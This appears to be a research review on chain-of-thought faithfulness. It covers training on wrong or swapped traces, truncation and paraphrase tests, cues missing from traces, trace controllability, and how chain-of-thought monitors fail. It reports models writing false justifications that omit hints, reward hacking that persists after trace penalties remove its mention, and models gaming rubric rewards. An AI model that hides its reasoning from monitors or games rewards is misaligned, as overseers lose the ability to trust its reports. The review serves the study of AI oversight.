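Four kinds of model trained on e-SNLI explanations had similar BLEU scores, from 19.4 to 20.9, but their LAS scores ranged from −15.8 to 6.7. Human explanations had a LAS score of 4.3. Models that wrote an explanation for a particular label did better on LAS than those that wrote one from the input alone. LAS is therefore more informative than BLEU, which measures word overlap. A high LAS score is still limited evidence of faithfulness, because the observer predicts the model's output for the same input that the explanation is about. A good justification of the label could help the observer even if the model had used a cue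 instead.

Crowd workers' ratings didn't track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, so training on human approval could well reward explanations for restating the answer.

### Copying reasoning traces

The same word-by-word loss now trains models to write reasoning traces. In STaR, a model trains on its own traces after a filter removes those that end in a wrong answer. The filter doesn't check the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 12% right by luck, so 52% of its traces pass the filter. Of those, 12 in 52, or 23%, contain no sound reasoning. With two choices, the share is 30 in 70, or 43%.

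Zelikman and colleagues found faulty reasoning in some traces that reached correct answers to commonsense questions. Some of these traces just asserted that the question implied the answer. Filtering traces by whether the answer was correct worked better for adding numbers of up to five digits, where a mistake in the working almost always led to a wrong sum. Accuracy on addition reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. When they sampled more varied attempts, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning. Training on these made the models worse, and their written working for addition became meaningless.

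In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace had a teacher explain the correct answers to commonsense questions and trained three students on the explanations. One student, GPT-2, scored 63.1% on one dataset when trained on answers alone, 67.2% when the explanation came before the answer, and 70.9% when it came after. Every student scored higher on all three datasets when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before.

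A student trained this way can stop as soon as it has answered, so the explanation can't have helped it reach that answer. The training must have changed how it handled the question. Training a model to write explanations can therefore improve its answers even when it doesn't use an explanation to reach them.

Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of each explanation. GPT-2 still scored 69.6% when the scrambled text came after the answer, but its accuracy fell to 34.6% when the text came before. Part of that drop may be because the model failed to answer at all, since student models trained on heavily masked explanations often kept writing mask symbols until they hit the length limit.

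Shuffling removes the argument but keeps the vocabulary. GPT-2 reached 71.3% with a small set of words chosen by their gradients, but only 63.8% with words chosen using Word2Vec, an older way of measuring similarity between words. The students seem to have benefited from particular words that connected the question to the answer, even without a coherent explanation.

### Right answers after wrong traces

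In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) removed the connection between trace and problem altogether. They trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed every square the algorithm considered along with its estimated cost, so a program could check each step. In the swapped condition, each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace for a different maze.

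They trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, and also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written in English. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. The Kruskal and depth-first test mazes also have no loops, while the "drunkard's walk" mazes look more like caves. These are the percentages of correct paths:

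| Model | Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

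For the network trained from scratch, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and both were far better than no traces. After training on swapped traces, none of the traces the network produced were valid for the maze it was given. This is strong evidence that, in this setting, the gain didn't come from learning to search the maze in writing. It might have come from the extra computation before the answer or from the extra training text. Training on equally long strings of filler would help distinguish these explanations.

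Valmeekam and colleagues call the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with this, but the table suggests otherwise. Swapped traces were slightly worse than answers alone on three kinds of maze and much worse on the fourth. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, so the content of the trace mattered there, at least for a model that could already use English. The researchers warn that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, in which case it mainly needed to learn the answer format.

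They also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. This might explain why irrelevant reasoning hurt STaR's models, which trained on a mix of good and bad traces.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably repair the traces either. In one network already trained on correct traces for cave-like mazes, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%.

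Mazes are an artificial task, so results on ordinary questions are useful. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on short traces that classified a question and quoted the facts needed to answer it. The wrong traces gave the wrong category and the wrong facts, followed by the right answer. CoTemp QA asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI tests simple reasoning about short stories. The accuracies are in percent:

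| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

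Training on correct traces beat training on wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the only one with a larger model. It beat training on answers alone in only two. So correct traces didn't guarantee better answers, but the results don't show that the traces' content was irrelevant.

The wrong traces may also have been less misleading than intended. After training on them, Llama-3.2-1B still quoted the right facts for 73.6% of CoTemp QA questions, close to the 79.4% after training on correct traces. Such a high rate is hard to explain if the wrong traces contained only useless facts.

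*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), by the same researchers, compares traces that people find easy or hard to follow. The researchers trained four models on CoTemp QA using DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterward, or the short correct traces from their other study. DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Readers rated these traces lowest, at about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on questions about clarity and faithfulness, compared with 4.6 to 4.9 for the short traces.

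Although each group of 25 people read only one kind of trace, and all of them saw the same five questions, the difference in ratings is large enough to be convincing. The reason DeepSeek-R1's traces were better for training is less clear, because they differed from the others in length and content as well as readability. The study does show that a trace can be useful to a student model without being easy for a person to read. Readers' ratings don't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

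### How far the comparison with random rationales goes

Wrong and swapped traces serve much the same purpose as the random rationales Shrestha and colleagues used for image questions. But a shuffled explanation still contains the words that connect a question to its answer, and a swapped trace still looks like a search through a maze. Because both keep some useful information, these controls can test whether the content has to make sense or fit the problem, but they can't show that any text would work.

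Model size and question difficulty also limit the results. The largest models in these studies had 8 billion parameters, and many of the questions needed only one or two facts. Current language models use traces to work through much harder problems, where an intermediate error could make the answer wrong. Bhambri and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions about supplied passages, partly because checkable traces are generally difficult to produce for mathematics and programming. The Qwen3-8B maze results are a reason to expect that a trace's content matters more when the model can use it.

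### Scoring words or scoring responses

Some methods score a trace by comparing it with the model's behavior. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a trace if another model can use it to predict the answer to a changed question. A trace that mentions the director's name would score well if removing the name changes the verdict. This takes more computation than copying text, because the model has to answer both versions of each question, another model has to make the prediction, and the first model may need up to ten attempts to rewrite a misleading trace. The method aims to make the trace accurate, so the model can still rely on the name.

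The table compares training on the words alone with training on the model's responses to changes:

| | Text-targeted training | Mechanism-targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss reads | The probability of each word in the target explanation, or a score for the finished text | How the output responds when an input feature or internal state changes |
| What it leaves free | Which features decide the answer, and whether the answer depends on the explanation | Responses to changes that training didn't include, and the wording of any explanation |
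| What it costs | Explanations from people or a stronger model, then ordinary fine-tuning | Decisions about which features should matter, plus gradients or extra runs on changed inputs |
| What would show changed reliance | Changing the cue alters fewer answers than it does after training on answers alone or on swapped explanations | Changing the cue in ways that training didn't include alters fewer answers than it does after training on answers alone or with random marks |

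## How far the trace takes part in the computation

The best reason to doubt that findings about highlights apply to reasoning traces is that a language model generates its answer with the trace as part of its input, so changing the trace can change the answer. Most classifiers don't take their own highlights as input, so rewriting every highlight from such a movie-review classifier would leave its verdicts unchanged. If a language model's answer does come from the written reasoning, training that changes the reasoning should also change how the model reaches its answers.

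How much the computation relies on the trace depends on the task. Suppose a model has to start with 7, multiply by 6, subtract 15, divide by 3 and then do 40 more operations. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence without writing anything. If it writes down 42, 27 and 9 as it goes, it can read each result back and do one operation at a time. Changing the 27 to 30 would then make the next number 10 and alter the results that follow.

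The same model could answer "Paris" immediately when asked for the capital of France. If it writes a paragraph about the Seine first, that paragraph is part of its input when it answers, but a paragraph about soup would almost certainly lead to the same answer. So training could rewrite this trace as freely as it could rewrite a highlight.

Reading a trace doesn't show which of these cases it belongs to, since a model can write out steps for a problem it has already solved. Researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

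### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several tests of this kind, which later studies adapted. The simplest is truncation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a version in which the model sees only the beginning of its trace and must answer without writing any more. This tests how much of the trace the model needs to reach the answer it would have given with all of it. If the model reaches that answer after the first of ten steps, the other nine contributed little.

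*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the test. Let q be the question, a the answer and r₁ to r_n the steps of the trace. The score for step i is:

s_i = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_(i−1))

Suppose the model gives the correct answer to the long calculation a probability of 0.95 after the full trace, but only 0.05 if the trace stops before step 20. The score for step 20 is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. For the capital of France, the probabilities might be 0.99 with the trace and 0.98 without it, which gives a score of 0.01 for the first step. The score compares the full trace with one that lacks step i and everything after it, so a high score doesn't show that step i mattered by itself.

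Corruption tests put a mistake into the trace. If the model then changes its answer, the answer depended at least partly on the trace. Lanham and colleagues had a language model write the mistakes. *Question Decomposition* also tested reasoning that breaks a question into smaller ones, and models changed their answers much more often when this reasoning contained a mistake than when an ordinary trace did. The way a model sets out its reasoning can therefore affect how much its answer depends on that reasoning.

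An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that corrects the false 30 to 27 will keep its answer even though it followed the trace closely. The mistake may also be so unnatural that the model behaves oddly, as classifiers can when most of a text's words are missing. *LIFT* uses truncation partly to avoid this problem, although a trace that stops halfway through a calculation may also be unnatural.

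*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corruption of the trace with measurements of the model's internal states to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the output. The tasks are matching brackets, chaining logical statements and solving arithmetic problems. The analysis covers only examples that the model answered correctly. This separates poor reasoning from failure at the task, but it excludes wrong answers produced by a cue, the cases that matter most for monitoring.

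Paraphrasing a trace changes its wording but keeps its meaning, which tests whether the model is storing information in a form that people can't read, such as a code in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the beginning of each trace and let the model continue from there. If a code mattered, the paraphrase would erase the encoded reasoning and the model would have to redo it. The share of answers that matched the original should then have stayed flat or fallen as they paraphrased more of the trace. On most tasks, it rose smoothly instead. Two tasks were slight exceptions, but the researchers concluded that any encoded reasoning was not an important source of accuracy in their models, which are now more than three years old.

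How much a model relies on its trace also seems to depend on how it learned to reason. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model on analytical and commonsense questions, where writing a trace often helps little or even lowers accuracy. Distilled reasoning models, which learn from a stronger model's traces, relied heavily on their own traces. Instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests, and models trained to reason without distillation often used the trace to justify an answer they had already reached. The result for distilled models fits Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that a student's accuracy collapsed when scrambled text came before its answer.

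Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a trace can steer a model's answer without faithfully reflecting its reasoning. Suppose the director's name inclines a model toward "negative". The model writes three complaints about the plot, and reading them back makes it more confident in that answer. A truncation test would show that the answer depends on the complaints, but the trace would still omit the influence of the name. The tests measure whether the trace affects the answer, so they can't rule out other influences.

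### Rewording a current model's mathematics

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a paraphrase test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at solving mathematics problems. Anything the model needed from the text was therefore in its meaning, which people can read, and not in its exact wording.

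The paraphrase result alone doesn't show that the model used its reasoning at all, because a model that ignored its trace would easily pass a paraphrase test. Anthropic found separately that the model could handle much longer mathematics tasks with a trace than without one, measured by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its performance on software tasks also improved when it could reason for longer. Together, these results are good evidence that the trace helps the model do mathematics, and that it does so legibly.

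Paraphrase tests don't show that the trace is complete. If a trace leaves out the director's name, a paraphrase leaves it out too, and the answer stays the same. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's trace gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It claims only that if a model leaves a topic out of its trace, it must do any thinking about that topic inside a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces each token. That limits how many steps the hidden thinking can have.

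However, models can gain something even from text with no relevant content. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview benefits to a limited extent from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. Each extra token gives the model another run through its layers, and it can use these runs to do several pieces of work in parallel. This might help it check ten unrelated facts, but it would help much less with the long calculation, where each operation depends on the result of the previous one.

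Anthropic tested paraphrases only on mathematics and notes that some harmful behavior, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need many steps of reasoning. A technical error also exposed some traces to the reward code during training, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this affected how the model reasons.

### Cues that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested directly whether models mention what influenced their answers. They planted cues in multiple-choice tests. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

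In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar test on two models that, unlike those, had been trained to reason at length. They added hints to test questions, then checked whether the trace mentioned the hint when the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A monitor that looked for mentions of the hint would have missed most of these cases. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

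Newer models' traces can also leave out what influenced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI makes a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and a second model reads the trace to judge whether the change influenced the answer. On a set of health questions labeled "Patient Opinion", the change shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the change more often than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone who read only the trace would have missed some of these admissions.

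Not everyone agrees that an unmentioned cue makes a trace unfaithful. Exame describes a 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava show that a cue can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed because they didn't mention the cue were faithful by other measures. In the movie-review example, the director's name might make a model look harder for flaws, find real ones and base its verdict on them. Each written step would then be part of how it reached the verdict.

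This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a fabrication, but a developer can't tell from the trace whether the name affected the verdict. Changing the name and running the model again would still be the better test.

Whether a trace omits a cue also depends on how much work the model must do to use it. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot describes replicating a finding by Emmons and colleagues across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint required real computation, they had to write it out in the trace. A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without writing a word, as with the question about France, but if the hint gives C only at the end of a long calculation, the model has to write down working that a monitor can find.

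A trace that leaves out the real reason may be worse for a monitor than no trace. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior for violations. It failed to flag 19% of the records that contained one when it could read only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. Exame points out that OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests, traces helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. Still, the result resembles the case Jacovi and Goldberg worry about, in which a judge trusts a persuasive explanation.

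### Writing a trace to order

If a model can change its trace on request and still answer correctly, training could presumably change the trace without changing the answer. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. To measure it, OpenAI released CoT-Control in March 2026, a set of more than 13,000 tasks described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain relevant words or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

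The 13 models that OpenAI tested were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI presumably didn't count as current.) The models usually understood what they had to do. In an example from The Decoder, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake in its trace and then used it four more times. The same models followed such instructions 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the instructions applied to their final outputs.

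Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace raised its score slightly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI found these results reassuring but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

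Six months later, OpenAI ran part of the same test on GPT-6 Astra and found much greater control. Long traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control over its traces also increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

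In two of OpenAI's examples, Astra controlled the style of one trace and the content of the other. In the first, it had to solve a physics problem about decaying particles while alternating capital and lowercase letters in its trace. It did so, and the trace still contained the working. In the second, it had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question in its trace. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. Since that trace had nothing to do with the answer, the model must have found the answer without it.

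In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control. They also found that models did better without any trace after some changes to the architecture, and when the base model (the model before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers normally try to lower it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

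The March and November findings on reinforcement learning don't strictly contradict each other, because the later finding is that reinforcement learning *can* increase control. But OpenAI has not explained why the effect changed direction. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't the reason.

The training tasks may be part of the explanation. OLMo-3-7B trained only on mathematics, where reward comes from getting the answer right and following strange instructions about style earns nothing. OpenAI presumably trained Astra on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following instructions closely. That habit could carry over to instructions about the trace.

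Another possible reason is that Astra needs its trace less. OpenAI found that the increase in control was correlated with an increase in what the model can do without written reasoning. A model that doesn't need the trace for its working can write almost anything there, including sentences about mugs and sunlight. For OLMo-3-7B, learning mathematics may have made the written working more important, leaving less room for other content. This explanation fits both results, but a correlation can't establish it, since a more capable model might be better both at controlling its trace and at working without one. Training similar models on mathematics alone and on mixed tasks, and measuring both abilities during training, would help to separate the two explanations.

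The trend extends beyond OpenAI. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its trace on request better than earlier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan also acknowledged that stronger base models can do more reasoning without showing it in the trace.

The ability to reshape a trace does not imply an intent to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's November tests, models with more control over their traces were no more successful at evading monitors. But the comparison with rationale supervision does not depend on intent, because the attention penalty produced misleading highlights in classifiers that had no intentions.

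### Where the older findings should carry over

The findings from rationale supervision should apply best when the model could have answered without a trace, as it usually can when judging a movie review. If a reward favors traces that discuss the plot, a model can learn to discuss the plot while still basing its verdicts on the director's name, just as Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers kept using pronouns. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because the verdicts are as accurate as before.

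The lessons of rationale supervision should apply least when the model can't do the task without writing. If a trace reward discouraged intermediate results in a long calculation, a model that left them out would start getting the answer wrong and lose outcome reward. The model could still change the style of the trace, as Astra did with its capital letters, but it would have to keep the numbers in some form, which could in principle be a code. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and Anthropic's paraphrase test suggests the same for mathematics.

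Many tasks combine steps that a model has to write down with steps that it can do without the trace. Suppose a model handles an insurance claim by adding up 15 repair bills and then deciding whether the claim looks honest. It may need the trace for the total but not for the judgment about honesty, which could depend on the claimant's name. A truncation test would show that the answer depends heavily on the trace, and a monitor could check every sum, but neither would reveal the influence of the name. Dependence on the trace therefore ensures only that the steps the model has to write down are visible, and cues often affect the answer through the other steps.

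As models improve, they may no longer need to write out calculations that earlier models did, so developers need to repeat the truncation tests for each new model. Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra also writes shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves more of them nearly empty, which accounts for most of the drop in what a monitor can learn from them.

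## When a reward on the trace conflicts with the reward on the answer

A developer who finds reward hacking in a model's traces might penalize the model for writing about it. The model may then stop writing about the hack but keep using it.

Suppose a model writes programs and earns a reward of 1 when a program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time. A hack, such as a program that handles only the tested cases, passes 90% of the time. The developer subtracts 0.7 whenever the trace mentions the hack. The table compares the average reward under this penalty with the average if the developer penalized the hack itself, whatever the trace says:

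| Behavior | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the hack | Penalty for the hack itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hack that the trace mentions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hack that the trace doesn't mention | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the penalty is for mentioning a hack in the trace, a mentioned hack gets less reward than honesty, but an unmentioned one gets three times as much. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it never applies to the unmentioned hack. Penalizing the hack itself gives honesty the highest reward, and the model gains nothing by leaving the hack out of its trace.

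The attention penalty of Pruthi and colleagues had the same flaw, since their classifiers could avoid it and still use the forbidden words. Unlike those classifiers, a language model has to produce an unmentioned hack before reinforcement learning can make it more likely, but a single example could have a large effect. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains eight honest ones, seven open hacks and one unmentioned hack, each with the average reward in the table. The group's average is 0.29. The honest attempts are almost exactly average and the unmentioned hack is 0.61 above it, so training would mostly reinforce the unmentioned hack.

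The result would be different if the model needed its trace to plan the hack. If leaving the plan out of the trace cut the hack's success rate to 20%, honesty would earn the highest reward even with the penalty on the trace.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes experiments that found that penalizing suspicious reasoning can remove evidence of reward hacking from traces while the hacking continues. A trace that omits or disguises considerations that shaped the model's behavior is usually called obfuscated reasoning.

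### Rewarding correct steps

Not every trace reward creates this conflict. DeepSeek-R1's reward for keeping to one language mostly avoided it, since a model can write almost any reasoning in one language. Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning, can support the outcome reward. Suppose careful reasoning gives the right answer 80% of the time and careless reasoning 50%, and the developer adds 0.3 to the reward for a trace with no mistakes. Both rewards then favor careful reasoning, so neither trains the model to hide it.

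*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school math problems. The outcome-based version trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. The process-based version trained the same model on solutions written by people.

They also trained two reward models, which score solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. Annotators provided its training data by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

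For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. They also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. For example, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one the process reward model scored highest, and then trained on the finished solutions.

The table gives two error rates in percent. Among solutions with a correct final answer, trace error is the share in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

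| Training | How they chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
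| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but the traces contained more mistakes. One solution with the right answer included the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The trace error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if only mistakes that both raters saw were counted, and 31.7% if mistakes that either saw were counted.

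The outcome reward model reduced trace error surprisingly well. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They expect process and outcome feedback to agree less outside mathematics, where bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

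*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used much more human feedback and harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct. The solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a single bad step can make the whole score low. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06.

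Choosing the solution that the process reward model scored highest gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions.

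Lightman and colleagues never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results are strong evidence that step labels produce a better judge of mathematics, but don't show how a step reward affects the model it trains. They argue that process supervision is also safer because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". This is convincing only if the chain of thought determines what the model does. A model that remembered the answer could earn the full step reward by writing a correct derivation that it hadn't used to reach that answer.

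### Rubrics for reasoning traces

Models do seem to take this kind of shortcut. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward. Some of its solutions jumped to the right answer without a valid derivation, which they call a miracle step. When they made the model answer without writing any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems it had solved through other kinds of faulty reasoning. They consider memorization a likely cause but haven't proved it.

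One experiment replaced the outcome reward with a rubric score. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each problem, and a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's scoring rated each whole trace from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

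Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, but its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, so the traces probably improved. However, these results describe only what the model wrote, and a model that still remembered the answer but had learned to write a full derivation would improve in the same way. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer increased from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to more detailed reasoning, but it could also mean that some of the added steps played no part in reaching the answer. Corrupting a step and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these explanations.

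Another drawback of scoring a whole trace is that good and bad steps get the same reward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined 1,000 solutions and found that 18.2% of steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, while 49.9% of steps were right in solutions with wrong answers. They had a judge model match each rubric criterion to a step, so that the reward or penalty applied only to the words of that step. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when the rubric scored the whole trace.

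They also measured how often a solution had both a right answer and no wrong steps. On AIME 2025, this rose from 34.5% with whole-trace training to 46.7% with step-by-step training, but the samples were small (10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30). About half of the improvement came from more right answers, and the rest came from fewer wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Two of the 12 correct solutions from whole-trace training contained wrong steps, compared with none of the 14 from step-by-step training. They call this measure the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", although a step can be correct without having helped to produce the answer.

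### Steps supported by a source

When a model answers questions about a document, a step reward can check whether the document supports each step. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes this support from whether the steps reflect the model's own decision process. If a model misreads a contract and writes down its misreading, the trace may accurately reflect the model's reasoning but contradict the contract.

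One study trained three models with a reward for the final answer, with and without an added reward for the reasoning steps. In the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the answer reward alone lowered the share of supported steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding the step reward raised the share to 74.6% and slightly improved the answers. In the larger models, the share was only one to three percentage points higher with the step reward than without it. The model that judged whether steps were supported had also helped label the training data for the scorer behind the step reward, so it might share some of the scorer's mistakes. The pattern was similar with a second judge.

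Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave step rewards only when the final answer was right. Each supported sentence then earned 1 and each unsupported one lost 1, before any other penalties. If the answer was wrong, the whole trace got −1. When a checker found an unsupported sentence, the model also tried again from just before it, so that training could compare the two versions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

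They also tested whether errors in the trace affected other answers. They took false statements from traces that ended in a right answer and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The original model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions. This figure overstates the problem because they kept only the question with the most errors out of every five, but it still suggests that some of the false statements reflected real misunderstandings.

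After training with the step rewards, 65.5% of the model's answers to these questions were supported, compared with 52.9% after training on answers alone. This is better evidence of improvement than cleaner traces, because it measures the model's answers to new questions. Much of the benefit may have come from the second attempts rather than the sentence scores. Without the second attempts, 67.2% of answers on the ordinary tests were supported, barely above the 66.2% before training.

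### Hacking a reward for good reasoning

A model can also exploit a step reward that agrees with the outcome reward. Nie and colleagues found that rewarding supported sentences led the model to write true sentences that added nothing, so they penalized repetition. Xie and colleagues found that using a rubric to reward whole traces raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4. Rewarding individual steps reduced this to 14.8.

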